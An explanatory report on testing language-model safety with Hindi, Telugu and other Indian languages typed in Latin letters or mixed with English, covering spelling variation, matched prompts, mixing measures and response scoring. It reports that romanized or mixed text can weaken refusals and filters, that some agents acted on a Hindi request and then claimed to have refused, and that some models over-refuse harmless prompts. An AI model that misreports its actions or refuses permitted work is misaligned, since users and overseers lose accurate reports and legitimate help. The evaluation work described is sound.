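# Safety of language models when Indian languages are mixed with English or typed in Latin letters

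## How Indian languages are typed, and how chatbots are kept safe

Most of India's major languages have their own scripts. Hindi and Marathi use Devanagari, and Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Bengali each use a different one. On phones and computers, people often type these languages in Latin letters and mix English words into the same sentence. Chatbots receive a good deal of such text. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to reply to what users type. Developers also train the model to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material, using examples mostly from English and a few other widely used languages. Refusals learned from these examples may not carry over to Hindi spelled by sound in Latin letters.

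### One sentence, several written forms

Code-mixing means using words or grammar from two languages in one sentence or conversation. In *I am borrowing ya mixing?*, a study of Hindi and English on Facebook, Bali, Sharma and colleagues (2014) use the term only for mixing inside a sentence and call a change between sentences code-switching. Their example of code-switching is "I was going for a movie yesterday. raaste men mujhe Sudha mil gayi", where the second sentence is Hindi for "I met Sudha on the way". The code-mixed version is "Main kal movie dekhne jaa rahi thi and raaste me I met Sudha". Papers on language models mostly ignore the distinction, and it rarely matters for testing because the model has to handle two languages in one input either way.

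Romanization means writing an Indian language in Latin letters, usually by sound and without a fixed spelling. Transliteration converts text from one script to another without translating it, as when किताब ("book") becomes "kitaab". The table shows one harmless question in four written forms, in Hindi and in Telugu, a Dravidian language of southern India that is unrelated to Hindi.

| Written form | Hindi | Telugu |
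|---|---|---|
| English | Where is my book? | Where is my book? |
| Native script | मेरी किताब कहाँ है? | నా పుస్తకం ఎక్కడ ఉంది? |
| Romanized | meri kitaab kahaan hai? | naa pustakam ekkada undi? |
| Code-mixed | meri book kahaan hai? | naa book ekkada undi? |

The romanized row contains no English. Hindi mixed with English, usually in Latin letters, is called Hinglish, and the Tamil equivalent is Tanglish. But mixing is independent of script, and a writer can also spell the English word "book" in Devanagari. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of about 1.3 million code-mixed conversations generated from news articles and blog posts, covers nine Indian languages, each in both a native-script and a romanized version.

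South Asian languages have no commonly used standard for writing their sounds in Latin letters, as Chinese has with pinyin, Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*. People write roughly what they hear, so spellings vary with regional pronunciation, the conventions each writer has picked up, and idiosyncrasy. In the comments under a single blog post, the Hindi word for corruption, भ्रष्टाचार, appeared as "bhrastachar", "bhrashtachar", "barashtachaar" and "bharastachar". The same written syllable can also be spelled differently in Latin letters depending on the sound that follows it. For example, सं is "sam" in "sampurn" (complete) but "san" in "sanskrit".

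To build a lexicon of such spellings, Roark and colleagues asked native speakers how they would write a given word in Latin letters and whether they could think of any other way. For the Tamil word for refugees, they got "agathigal" twice and "akathigal" once. Spellings of English loanwords vary too. For "temple" written in Tamil script, three answers were "temple" and one was "tempil". The lexicon averages 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi and 4.2 for Gujarati, though these averages depend partly on how many alternatives each person offered.

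A single Latin letter can also stand for more than one letter in an Indian language. Bengali has two letters for "t"-like sounds, and a long and a short "i". *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues, 2025) gives conversion rules for Bengali that map both letters in each pair to the same Latin letter. A reader uses context to tell which Bengali letter was meant, and a model has to do the same.

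The script of a sentence also doesn't show which language it is in. In *KiranaBench* (2026), a test in which a language model manages a neighbourhood shop, a program sorts the model's e-mails to suppliers by language. It counts an e-mail with enough Devanagari as Hindi. In the rest, it looks for words from a fixed list of romanized Hindi, and labels the e-mail English if they make up under a tenth of the words and Hinglish otherwise. The list omits eight Hindi words because they are also ordinary English words: do, main, lo, de, hum, hun, se and hi. In Hindi, "hum" means "we" and "do" means "two", so "hum do" ("the two of us") is a purely Hindi phrase that looks like two English words. The rule also labels fully Hindi sentences in Latin letters as Hinglish, the same as real mixtures. That may be good enough for deciding whether a supplier can read an e-mail, but in a safety test it would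 make it harder to tell whether the script or the mixing caused a failure.

Spelling by sound makes more Hindi words look like English ones. *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (2021) includes a crisis message beginning "Delhi NCR may bhukamp?", which asks about an earthquake in the Delhi region. Here "may" is the Hindi word for "in", which other people spell "mein" or "me".

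### How common these forms are

India's census does not list Hinglish as a language, as The Conversation's *The rise and rise of Hinglish in India* points out, so the counts come from samples of posts. For one of the best-known counts, Bali and colleagues collected about 7,000 posts and comments from four public Facebook pages in one week of October 2013. Some 93% were entirely in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari. This supports the claim that Latin letters dominated on these pages, but it does not give the share of *Hindi* typed in them, because the count includes posts in plain English. In the part of the sample that linguists labelled by hand, English stretches outnumbered Hindi ones by 698 to 398. On the BBC Hindi page, more words were in Devanagari than in Latin letters. Gharami and colleagues nevertheless cite the 93% as a fact about native Hindi speakers' posts.

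In the same study, about 24% of the Hindi stretches contained at least one English insertion, while 7% of the English stretches contained a Hindi one. English insertions are also more frequent per sentence. Most are nouns. English verbs are usually followed by a form of the Hindi verb for "to do", as in "admit karnaa".

Later evidence suggests that the use of Hinglish has grown. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Indian Twitter users, in which the proportion preferring Hinglish rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. These figures are second-hand and cover only people who post in public. According to the Lokmat Times, researchers studying Hinglish on X found that political posts mixed Hindi and English most heavily.

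Private messages are harder to study, because most romanized text is personal communication that never becomes available as data. One exception is a corpus of patients' WhatsApp messages to a health service. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages in that corpus were romanized.

Evidence about chatbots is even thinner. For *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025) asked 40 people in more than 15 Indian cities to paste in their latest prompts, typos included. All 238 prompts were in English or Hinglish, which the paper does not separate. This result is unsurprising because Khona recruited through LinkedIn and WhatsApp and got English-speaking urban professionals. Developers treat mixing as normal. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), which presents a set of test questions on Indian culture,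 says the company added Hinglish because mixing is so prevalent in conversation, and describes India as ChatGPT's second-largest market. In *Indic LLM-Arena*, written for the research group AI4Bharat, Khan (2025) calls mixing "the primary mode of communication for millions". In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute notes that Hinglish is common in software work as well as in conversation. None of these sources gives the share of chatbot prompts that are romanized or mixed, though the companies that run the chatbots could presumably count it.

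### Why people type this way

The difficulty of typing Indian scripts is probably one reason people use Latin letters instead. Devanagari has 47 base letters plus vowel marks and joined consonants, so typing it with 26 keys is slow and requires frequent switching between modes. But two observations suggest this isn't the only reason. Google's keyboard team reported in *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) that many Indian users strongly preferred Latin letters for languages such as Hindi even when they had a fully functional keyboard for the standard script. Roark and colleagues note that people also widely romanize Urdu and Sindhi, whose script is relatively easy to put on a keyboard.

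Habit and social meaning must explain the rest. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) mentions character limits, the ease of typing by sound on a phone, and conversational convenience. The Conversation's article adds that fluent English brings prestige and jobs in India, but mainly the urban upper classes get enough exposure to learn it, so a mixed style that more people can manage may spread faster than English itself.

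*A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) describes a study of 430,000 tweets in which Hindi–English bilinguals preferred Hindi for negative sentiment, and a follow-up in which they preferred it for swearing, though women swore more often in English. If the abusive part of a mixed message tends to be in Hindi, a filter trained on English will tend to miss it. The survey also reports an experiment in which bilingual users preferred a chatbot that mixed languages, and liked it best when it copied their own pattern, so better chatbots may well encourage more mixed-language text.

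### Two layers of protection

The first layer is refusal training, which changes the model itself. A model that has only learned from a large body of text will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on example conversations that show the replies they want. They also collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. When a prompt asks for something harmful, the preferred reply is a refusal. The adjustments are spread across the model's numerical parameters rather than stored as a list of forbidden words, and the model has to generalise from the examples to requests it has never met.

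The second layer consists of filters outside the model. The simplest is a list of banned words. A guard model, which is a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe, is more capable. A service can run a guard model on the user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot, and on the reply before it reaches the user. Spelling variation is most obviously a problem for banned-word lists. A list containing one of the four spellings of the Hindi word for corruption would let the other three through. Guard models can generalise across spellings, but only as far as their training allows.

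There are reasons to expect problems in both layers. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that the preference data used in training comes from a few languages, and that safety training transfers unevenly to the others. How well it transfers depends on how much text in the new language the model was trained on, and on how closely the model's internal representation of a sentence matches that of its English counterpart. If "meri kitaab kahaan hai?" and "Where is my book?" have nearly the same representation, whatever the model learned about one should apply to the other. The representation of a romanized sentence in an unfamiliar spelling may not match the English one as closely.

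Other evidence suggests that safety training in English should help at least somewhat in other languages. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which further training on a small set of toxic text in one language broke a model's safety behaviour in other languages too, which implies that the languages share some of the mechanism behind refusals. But that mechanism is easily damaged. In another experiment they cite, researchers taught a model a new language with entirely harmless data, and its refusals still got worse. Developers who adapt a general model to an Indian language face this risk even if their data is clean.

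The two layers can also fail separately. A model that does not understand a harmful request may give a useless reply, which does little damage. The danger is greater when a large model reads romanized Hindi well but has not learned to refuse harmful requests in it, and the smaller guard model meant to screen those requests cannot read it.

### From labelling words to refusing requests

Research on mixed text is older than chatbots, and for most of its history it had little to do with refusals. *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* surveyed what language software could do with mixed text in crisis response, health care, political campaigning, fake news and hate speech. The standard tests of the period were GLUECoS and LinCE, two collections of tasks from 2020. Das and colleagues describe them as classification exercises, such as labelling each word's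 part of speech, that don't measure whether a system can follow an instruction in mixed language. *A Survey of Code-switching* warned in 2023 that researchers were probably overestimating how well their systems handled mixed text, because there were so few real products and the standard tests covered only a handful of simple tasks.

The same year, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, refused harmful requests much less often when the requests were translated from English into languages with little training data. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. They distinguished ordinary users, who meet weaker protection by accident when they write in an underrepresented language, from attackers, who choose the language on purpose and add malicious instructions. Unsafe replies were substantially more common in the languages with less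 data. Both studies translated whole requests, so they did not test Hindi typed in Latin letters or mixed with English.

These results come from models that developers have since replaced several times, and newer models understand Indian languages much better. Sharma and colleagues asked four recent models to rewrite 142 English exchanges in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. For Hindi, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced any unusable responses. But Gemini 2.5 Flash slipped into Telugu script in 24 of its 142 Telugu responses, and Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged in 16. Annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) also observed that models tend to put Devanagari into mixed text where people would type Latin letters.

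Those tests measure writing, and better comprehension could make a model more or less safe. A model that understands a romanized request can more easily recognise harm in it, but can also more easily give a harmful answer that works. Dan and colleagues still list mixing and transliteration among the things that weaken both refusals and filters, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023 to 2025, so the 2023 failure rates are a poor guide to current models. Researchers need to test directly, on romanized and mixed text, whether a model still refuses the harmful requests it refuses in English without also refusing harmless ones, whether the filters around it still catch toxic text, and whether it still answers ordinary questions correctly.

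## Writing matched test prompts in each form

Testing whether written form affects a model's safety requires matched prompts, versions of one request that differ only in written form. If a model refuses a request in English but answers a vaguer or politer version in Hinglish, the wording may explain the difference better than the language does. To make matched prompts, testers choose which forms to compare, write or collect the requests, set how heavily the languages mix, convert the text to Latin letters, and ask native speakers whether every version means the same thing and sounds like something a person would type. An error at any step can be mistaken for a fault in the model.

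### Choosing the forms

Das and colleagues give a typical romanized, mixed question: "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", meaning "What do I have to do to get this loan?" It is mostly Hindi, written in Latin letters, with the English noun "loan". A tester who compared only this sentence with the English version could not tell which of these differences mattered. The grid below separates these differences. It replaces "yeh" with "is" because standard Hindi uses "is" for "this" before "loan ke liye".

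| | Devanagari | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi alone | इस कर्ज़ के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? | Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| Hindi mixed with English | इस लोन के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? | Is loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| English | – | What do I have to do to get this loan? |

Prompts in the same row differ only in script, and the Hindi and mixed rows differ by only one word. Comparing the English question with the Hindi one in Devanagari measures the combined effect of the language and its usual script. Suppose that romanizing the Hindi raises the harmful-response rate (the share of responses judged harmful) by five percentage points, mixing in English also raises it by five, and doing both raises it by thirty. The combination then adds twenty points beyond the two separate effects, which only a test with all four cells in the Hindi and mixed rows would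 reveal. Das and colleagues compare their romanized mixed prompts only with English ones, so their results cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the mixing.

In mixed text written in Devanagari, a writer can spell an English word such as "loan" in Devanagari (लोन) or leave it in Latin letters. Latin letters mark the word as English, which may matter to a model. *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?* (Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely several language models were to produce Hindi sentences with English verbs. The models' scores followed human preferences most consistently when the Hindi was in Devanagari and the English verb in Latin letters. Testers should use one convention throughout or treat the two as separate forms.

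In the Hindi-only row, "karz" also means debt in general, and many people would say "loan" when talking to a bank, so this version may be the least natural of the four.

### Writing or collecting the prompts

Collected messages have the spellings and language switches that people use, but they rarely come with an English version of the same request, and the most realistic ones are private. Public posts are easier to get but have their own style. Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* that a model may do badly on social media posts because of the language mixing or because of how people write there, and that testing only on such posts can't separate the two causes.

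Collections of mixed-language posts also contain unsuitable material. In *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, Srivastava and Singh (2021) examined ten Hinglish datasets and found posts entirely in English, posts cut off in the middle, and at least one that mixed English with Nepali. They know of no platform where people write only mixed text, so dataset builders always have to separate the mixed posts from the rest.

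Generated prompts, by contrast, match in content because a tester produces every form from the same English request. But a sentence translated from English often keeps English phrasing that no Hindi speaker would use, and a model could fail because of that phrasing rather than because the prompt is in Hindi.

Kodali and colleagues recommend using both kinds of text as standard practice. One way to combine them is to measure language switching and spelling in collected messages, then write matched prompts that resemble them. Another is to take a real mixed message, remove the personal details, and translate it into the other forms. Any stiff wording from translation then falls in the English version, which models handle best. Neither method yields many harmful requests, since few people post those in public. Bilingual writers could write these from a short description of what the user wants,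 without an English sentence to translate.

### Where a sentence can switch language

People who mix languages don't switch at random, and two linguistic theories propose rules for where a switch can occur. In Carol Myers-Scotton's matrix language frame, one language supplies the grammar of the whole sentence and the other supplies words or phrases that fill slots in it. The loan question fits this well, since Hindi provides the word order and the endings, and "loan" fills a noun slot. Under this theory, small grammatical words such as "that" or "from" cannot switch on their own, though they can come in as part of a longer phrase.

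The equivalence constraint, which Shana Poplack proposed in 1980, treats the two languages equally. Each part of the sentence has to be grammatical in its own language, and a switch can occur only where both grammars allow it.

Bhat, Choudhury and Bali (2016), in *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching*, turned both theories into programs and compared them on Hindi and English. One of their examples is "Saturday is boring from that perspective". In Hindi this is "Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se", or word for word "Saturday boring is that perspective from". The programs disagree about two of these three mixed versions:

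| Mixed sentence | Matrix language frame | Equivalence constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective | accepts | accepts |
| Shanivar neeras hai that perspective se | accepts | rejects |
| Shanivar neeras hai that nazariye se | rejects | accepts |

In the second sentence, the English phrase "that perspective" comes before "se", the Hindi word for "from". English grammar requires "from" to come first, so the equivalence constraint rules the sentence out. The matrix language frame allows it, because Hindi sets the word order. The third sentence swaps only the word "that". Both languages put "that" before the noun, which satisfies the equivalence constraint, but the matrix language frame forbids swapping a grammatical word by itself.

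Bhat and colleagues conclude that both models are "neither sound nor complete", meaning that each accepts some sentences that speakers would not say and rejects others that they would. For example, the equivalence constraint rejects "Our sambhavna of survival in this war is low", in which the only change is a Hindi noun for "chance". Bhat and colleagues loosened both models because real posts contained so many patterns that the rules did not allow.

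The theories still work better than random mixing. In *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing*, Pratapa and colleagues (2018) trained a language model partly on artificial mixed sentences and measured how well it predicted mixed text. Sentences that followed the equivalence constraint improved its predictions when sampled carefully, but randomly mixed sentences did not.

The best-known generator based on these theories is GCM, a free toolkit from Microsoft Research India (Rizvi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021). The user supplies the same sentence in two languages, such as English and Hindi. The program matches each word with its counterpart in the other language, divides the English sentence into nested phrases, and uses the word matches to apply that structure to the Hindi. It then generates the mixed sentences that the chosen theory permits. There can be a great many, so it selects a few, either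 at random or by their switch-point fraction. A switch point is a word in a different language from the word before it, and the fraction is the number of switch points divided by the number of words. In "Is loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega", the language switches at "loan" and again at "ke", so the fraction is 2/8, or 0.25.

Choosing by switch-point fraction brings the output closer to real text, but setting the target fraction requires a sample of real text. *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent* (2025), which used GCM for Arabic and English, took its target of 0.22 from natural mixed data. A tester working on Kannada or Gujarati would first need a sample of natural text that mixes that language with English.

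GCM also depends heavily on its input. Bhat and colleagues first tried using sentences from Google's and Bing's translators, but this failed even on short, simple sentences because their models need accurate, literal translations. Translation has improved greatly since 2016, but a more fluent translation can be less literal, so the problem may remain. *X-RiSAWOZ* (2023), a set of multilingual dialogues, used GCM for Hindi and English, and swapped matched words in the sentences for which GCM produced no output. Its data therefore contains two kinds of mixing.

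Rizvi and colleagues report that the equivalence constraint can produce grammatical sentences that feel unnatural to bilingual speakers. They built GCM mainly to produce training data in bulk, where a few awkward sentences matter little. A safety test may have only a few hundred prompts, so it makes more sense to have bilingual speakers choose from all the candidates for each request.

### Measuring how heavily a prompt mixes

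Testers also need to report how much English their mixed prompts contain, since a model that copes with one English noun may not cope with a switch every second word. The usual measure is the Code-Mixing Index, or CMI, which Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, introduced to compare collections of Facebook messages:

CMI = 100 × (1 − max wᵢ / (n − u))

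Here n is the total number of tokens (words, punctuation marks and emoticons), and u is the number of tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation, names and abbreviations. For each language i, wᵢ is the number of words in that language, and max wᵢ is the largest of these counts. If a text contains only names and punctuation, then n = u and the formula would divide by zero, so Das and Gambäck set the index to 0.

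"Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega" has eight words, seven of them Hindi and one English. Without the question mark, n = 8 and u = 0, so the index is 100 × (1 − 7/8) = 12.5. Counting the question mark would add one to both n and u and leave the index unchanged.

A text in two languages can score at most 50. The two word counts add up to n − u, so the larger one is at least half of n − u. The fraction in the formula is therefore at least 1/2, and the index is at most 100 × (1 − 1/2) = 50. A text reaches this maximum when the two word counts are equal. With three languages, the maximum is about 66.7.

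Srivastava and Singh examined ten datasets. Five came with a CMI, one of which was 75.76. A Hindi–English collection cannot reach that on the formula above, so the figure must come from a different calculation. A 2016 version of the CMI combines the original index with the proportion of switch points. Das and colleagues set their three mixing levels by replacing more and more kinds of English words with Indian ones, and they use the name CMI for the share of English words replaced. This share can rise while the standard CMI falls. If a writer replaces nine words of a ten-word English sentence with Hindi, the share replaced is 90%, but the standard CMI is only 10 because the result is nearly all Hindi. A test report should therefore give the formula along with the number.

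A mean CMI can mislead when it includes unmixed messages. Only 21% of Das and Gambäck's English–Bengali messages were mixed, so the mean CMI was 5.15 over all messages but 24.48 over the mixed ones.

More seriously, the index counts words but ignores their order. Srivastava and Singh swapped the two English words in "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge", which means that Father will now stay in the hospital. The new sentence said that the hospital would stay in Father, but its score was the same. The index also doesn't show which language supplies the grammar, since a sentence of seven English words and one Hindi word also scores 12.5.

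The CMI also depends on labelling every word correctly. In the grid's version of the loan question, a program could easily mistake the Hindi "is" for the English verb. It would then count six Hindi words and two English ones, doubling the CMI to 25. Srivastava and Singh ran five language-identification programs on mixed text, and the programs' labels produced clearly different scores. For a test set of ordinary size, labelling by hand is slow but probably worth it.

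People don't agree much on how mixed a sentence is, either. Srivastava and Singh asked three bilingual speakers to rate ten Hinglish sentences from 0 to 10 for degree of mixing and for readability. For the mixing in a sentence entirely in Hindi, two of them gave 0 and 1, and the third gave 9. The mixing and readability ratings also had no clear relation to each other. Ten sentences is a tiny sample, but *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed language, likewise finds no trustworthy score for filtering out poor generated sentences. Testers can use the CMI to check that "light" and "heavy" prompts differ in the amount of English, but not to judge whether the prompts are any good.

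### Converting the prompts to Latin letters

Software can romanize thousands of prompts in minutes, whereas collecting human spellings takes time and money. AI4Bharat offers two widely used resources for automatic romanization. Aksharantar contains 26 million word pairs in 21 languages, each giving a word in its native script and in Latin letters. IndicXlit is a small model trained to convert between the two. Gharami and colleagues say that Aksharantar was mostly mined from existing text collections, with about 100,000 pairs annotated by hand. They also say that it focuses more on standard forms of single words than on the noisy spelling of real messages.

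The Dakshina dataset, which contains Roark and colleagues' lexicon of human spellings, is closer to what people type than a conversion program's output. It covers 12 South Asian languages and can give a tester several attested spellings of a word, whereas a program would usually supply one.

IndoTranslit, the dataset that Gharami and colleagues built, is much larger than Dakshina, but software generated most of its spellings. Of its roughly 1.8 million Hindi pairs, a rule-based program romanized 1.66 million, and a Gemini model wrote another 150,000 to imitate casual typing. Only about 25,000 come from people, with 10,000 taken from Dakshina and 15,000 from text that users wrote. All 975,000 Bengali pairs come from conversion rules applied to Wikipedia. The dataset is therefore weak evidence of how people spell, though it may well be good training data for a romanization model.

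Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4.1 romanize the same Hindi sentences in a formal style, which follows strict letter-by-letter rules, and in a casual style. "They are dancing" became "vo naacha rahe hain" in the formal style and "wo naach rahe hain" in the casual one. In a survey of 32 people, the casual style was about as popular as Devanagari, and the formal style was far less popular. Few people would therefore choose to type a prompt in formal romanization.

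GPT-4.1's casual output was also too regular in the words around the verb, which it spelled almost identically every time. All 1,044 versions of one sentence had "wo", "rahe" and "hain", though people also write "woh" or "vo" for "wo". The verbs varied more. GPT-4.1 spelled a given verb the same way in all five test sentences only 47% of the time, which looks like human inconsistency. Choudhary and colleagues regard this variation as authentic, but they judged it by its frequency and consistency and did not compare it with a sample of human typing.

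Uniform spelling can bias a test in either direction. If the program always picks the most common spelling, that spelling probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and the test will make the model look more robust than it is. If the program picks a spelling nobody uses, the model may fail on text it would never receive. The posts that Srivastava and Singh quote contain "k" for "ke" and "dkhi" for "dekhi", and a test with one spelling per word doesn't measure how the model handles such variants. It would be better to write each romanized prompt in several spellings that people use, such as "Is loan k liye mujhe kya krna padega" beside the version in the grid, and to report how much the results vary between them.

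Conversion programs also make plain mistakes. The Tamil script has one letter for the sounds "k" and "g", so a program has to work out which is meant. One Tamil example in Das and colleagues' paper spells the word for "question" as "ghelvi", where Tamil speakers write "kelvi". Programs can also misspell English words that are written in an Indian script. The formal rules that Choudhary and colleagues used would turn लोन ("loan") into "lona". It is safer to leave the English words in their usual spelling and romanize only the rest.

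### Checking meaning and naturalness

A language model can write a Hinglish prompt in seconds, and it would be convenient if a model could also judge the result. Choudhary and colleagues tested something close to this. Hindi speakers can say "they are dancing" with a Hindi verb, as in "wo naach rahe hain", or with an English verb and "karna" ("to do"), as in "wo dance kar rahe hain". Both are grammatical, but speakers' preferences vary from verb to verb, and no theory fully explains them. For example, "eat karna" follows the rules but sounds wrong.

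The researchers put 30 pairs of Hindi and English verbs into five short Hindi sentences. Fourteen native Hindi speakers, all fluent in English, rated which version they preferred on a seven-point scale. They clearly preferred the Hindi verb in 13 pairs, such as the one for "tear", and the English verb in 3, including "kiss". They showed no clear preference in 12 pairs, such as "change", and were split on the other 2.

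The researchers then ran the same sentences through seven open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Sarvam families and calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model. Lower perplexity for the Hindi version counted as a preference for Hindi. They used these figures to sort the verbs into Hindi-preferred, English-preferred and freely mixable, and checked the categories against the human ratings. The models scored between 0.20 and 0.33 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for random guessing, and none was significantly better than chance. Their errors also leaned towards one language or the other. The largest Llama model favoured the Hindi verb in 23 of the 30 pairs, while Sarvam-1, an Indian model trained on a good deal of Indian-language text, favoured the English verb in 20.

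Sarvam-1 did much better on an easier task with human help. The researchers trained a simple classifier on its perplexities and some of the human ratings to identify only the verbs with a strong Hindi preference, and it reached 0.81. They call this an optimistic upper bound because they chose the best of many input combinations and had no separate data to confirm the result.

The study used only 30 verbs and 14 raters, mostly from central and northern India, so its results cannot represent all Hinglish. All seven models were base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The strongest commercial models were left out because their probabilities, which the study needed, are not available. A current chatbot asked to write a natural Hinglish sentence may do much better, but the study gives testers good reason not to assume so. The models' leanings are more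 worrying than their average error. If the model that writes the prompts favours Hindi verbs everywhere, every mixed prompt will be off in the same way, and a larger test set won't correct it. This matters in safety tests because verbs often name the action that makes a request harmful.

Native speakers therefore have to check the prompts, and they should judge meaning and naturalness separately. Das and colleagues had bilingual annotators rate naturalness on a three-point scale. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.615 and ranged from 0.48 for Bengali to 0.91 for Gujarati. To check meaning, they compared each half-mixed sentence with its English source using chrF, which measures how many short strings of letters two texts share. The average score was 67 out of 100, and they took this as confirming that the meaning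 survived. But a mixed sentence scores well if it keeps a lot of English, whatever happened to the rest, and a perfect Hindi translation would score close to zero.

A better check of meaning is to show a bilingual speaker only the Hindi or mixed version and ask them to say in English what it requests. The reviewer can then compare that answer with the original, and should check tone as well as content. Hindi has three levels of politeness for "you", which English doesn't mark, and an insult or threat may be milder in one language than in the other. Raters should come from the region and age group whose typing the test is meant to represent. If they reject one version of a request, the tester has to fix it or drop the request in every form. Removing only the bad version would leave each form with a different set of requests, so their scores would no longer be comparable.

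## Scoring responses and comparing forms

A tester sends every version of the matched prompts to the model and labels each response. Many studies use only two labels, for whether or not the model produced harmful material. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 22 people who design or evaluate such tests, notes that most research emphasises attack success rates. Two labels are too coarse for mixed and romanized text, because a low harmful-response rate in Hinglish may mean that the model recognised the harmful requests, that it couldn't read them, or that it refuses almost anything in Hinglish.

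### Four outcomes

Four labels are enough to separate these cases, provided that the test includes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

| Outcome | After a harmful request | After a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Safe | Over-refusal |
| Safe help | Safe | What the user wanted |
| Harmful help | Safety failure | Safety failure |
| Irrelevant or confused reply | Usually a comprehension failure | Usually a comprehension failure |

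A model can answer a harmful request with safe help, which is a useful reply that doesn't advance the harm. For example, it could tell a user who wants to break back into a stolen account how to recover it through the provider. Studies classify such replies differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe alternative as a refusal. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses the labels "safe", "unsafe" (which also covers factual errors), "refusal" and "ambiguous". Its definition of "safe" includes appropriate refusals, so a refusal can be labelled either "safe" or "refusal". Refusal rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

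Replies that begin with a warning and then help anyway are the hardest to label. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found such replies in Telugu and several other languages, and did not count a reply as a refusal if it ended up complying. Testers of agents, which are models that can use software tools, have to score actions as well as text, because in the Hindi part of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, some agents carried out a request and then told the user that they had refused it.

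The last outcome covers several kinds of reply. In their rewriting test, Sharma and colleagues counted empty responses, repetitive responses, copied English and text in the native script as unusable. In a safety test, an answer in the wrong language can still be harmful, so it's better to record the reply's language separately. One of the models that Vij and colleagues tested answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English.

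### Models that look safe or careful

A model can give harmful help less often in one language because it misunderstands more of the requests. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 10 of 100 harmful requests in English, and to 6 of the same 100 in romanized Telugu. If 40 of its Telugu replies were confused, it gave harmful help in response to 6 of the 60 requests it understood, which is 10%, the same rate as in English. This comparison is still rough, because the 60 requests it understood may have been the simpler ones.

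In the tests that Vij and colleagues describe, many Telugu responses counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. In one case, a model garbled the names of a pupil and a school, then declined to share private information about the person it had made up. With only two labels, that reply would count as a correct refusal. The testers added a "not applicable" label during the exercise and recommended more categories for off-topic, invented and mixed-language replies.

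Newer models produce far fewer unusable replies, at least in native scripts. Garg and colleagues tested four open models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, in English and five Indian languages. At most 3 of the 199 responses to harmful prompts were unusable in any combination of model, language and test condition. This result may not hold for romanized text, where spelling adds a further difficulty.

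Length limits can also make replies look confused. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Indian scripts often need more tokens than English for the same content. In Garg and colleagues' study, one model reached the limit in 12% to 22% of its responses to harmful prompts in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, but never in English. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri allowed only 200 tokens per response, and one of their published examples is a Kannada reply labelled "ambiguous" because it was incomplete. They attribute the high share of ambiguous replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi to models being weaker in those languages, but the limit may explain some of it. A reply can also look safe because it was cut off before the harmful part.

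Over-refusal makes a model look safer. In the plain test condition, Gemma-3-27B refused 93.0% of harmful prompts in Kannada and 71.9% in English. At least part of this difference is a general tendency to refuse in Kannada, because the model also refused 14.5% of *harmless* prompts in Kannada, compared with 1.0% in English. Over-refusal is much worse in older and smaller models. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of their harmless Punjabi prompts.

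Harmless prompts need matched versions too, because a model's refusal rate on harmless English text is weak evidence of its refusal rate on harmless Hinglish. Some of these prompts should contain words that sound dangerous out of context. For example, "Is process ko kaise kill karun?" is a question about how to stop a computer program, and a model that refuses to answer it has probably reacted to the English verb "kill".

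### Rules, people and judge models

The simplest way to score responses is with a rule, such as counting a reply as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't". This rule would miss "Maaf kijiye, main ismein madad nahi kar sakta" ("Sorry, I can't help with this"). Adding Hindi phrases to the rule helps only partly, because people and models spell "kijiye" and "nahi" in several ways. Many refusals also contain no stock phrase. Vij and colleagues report that outright refusals were rare in Telugu, where models mostly gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

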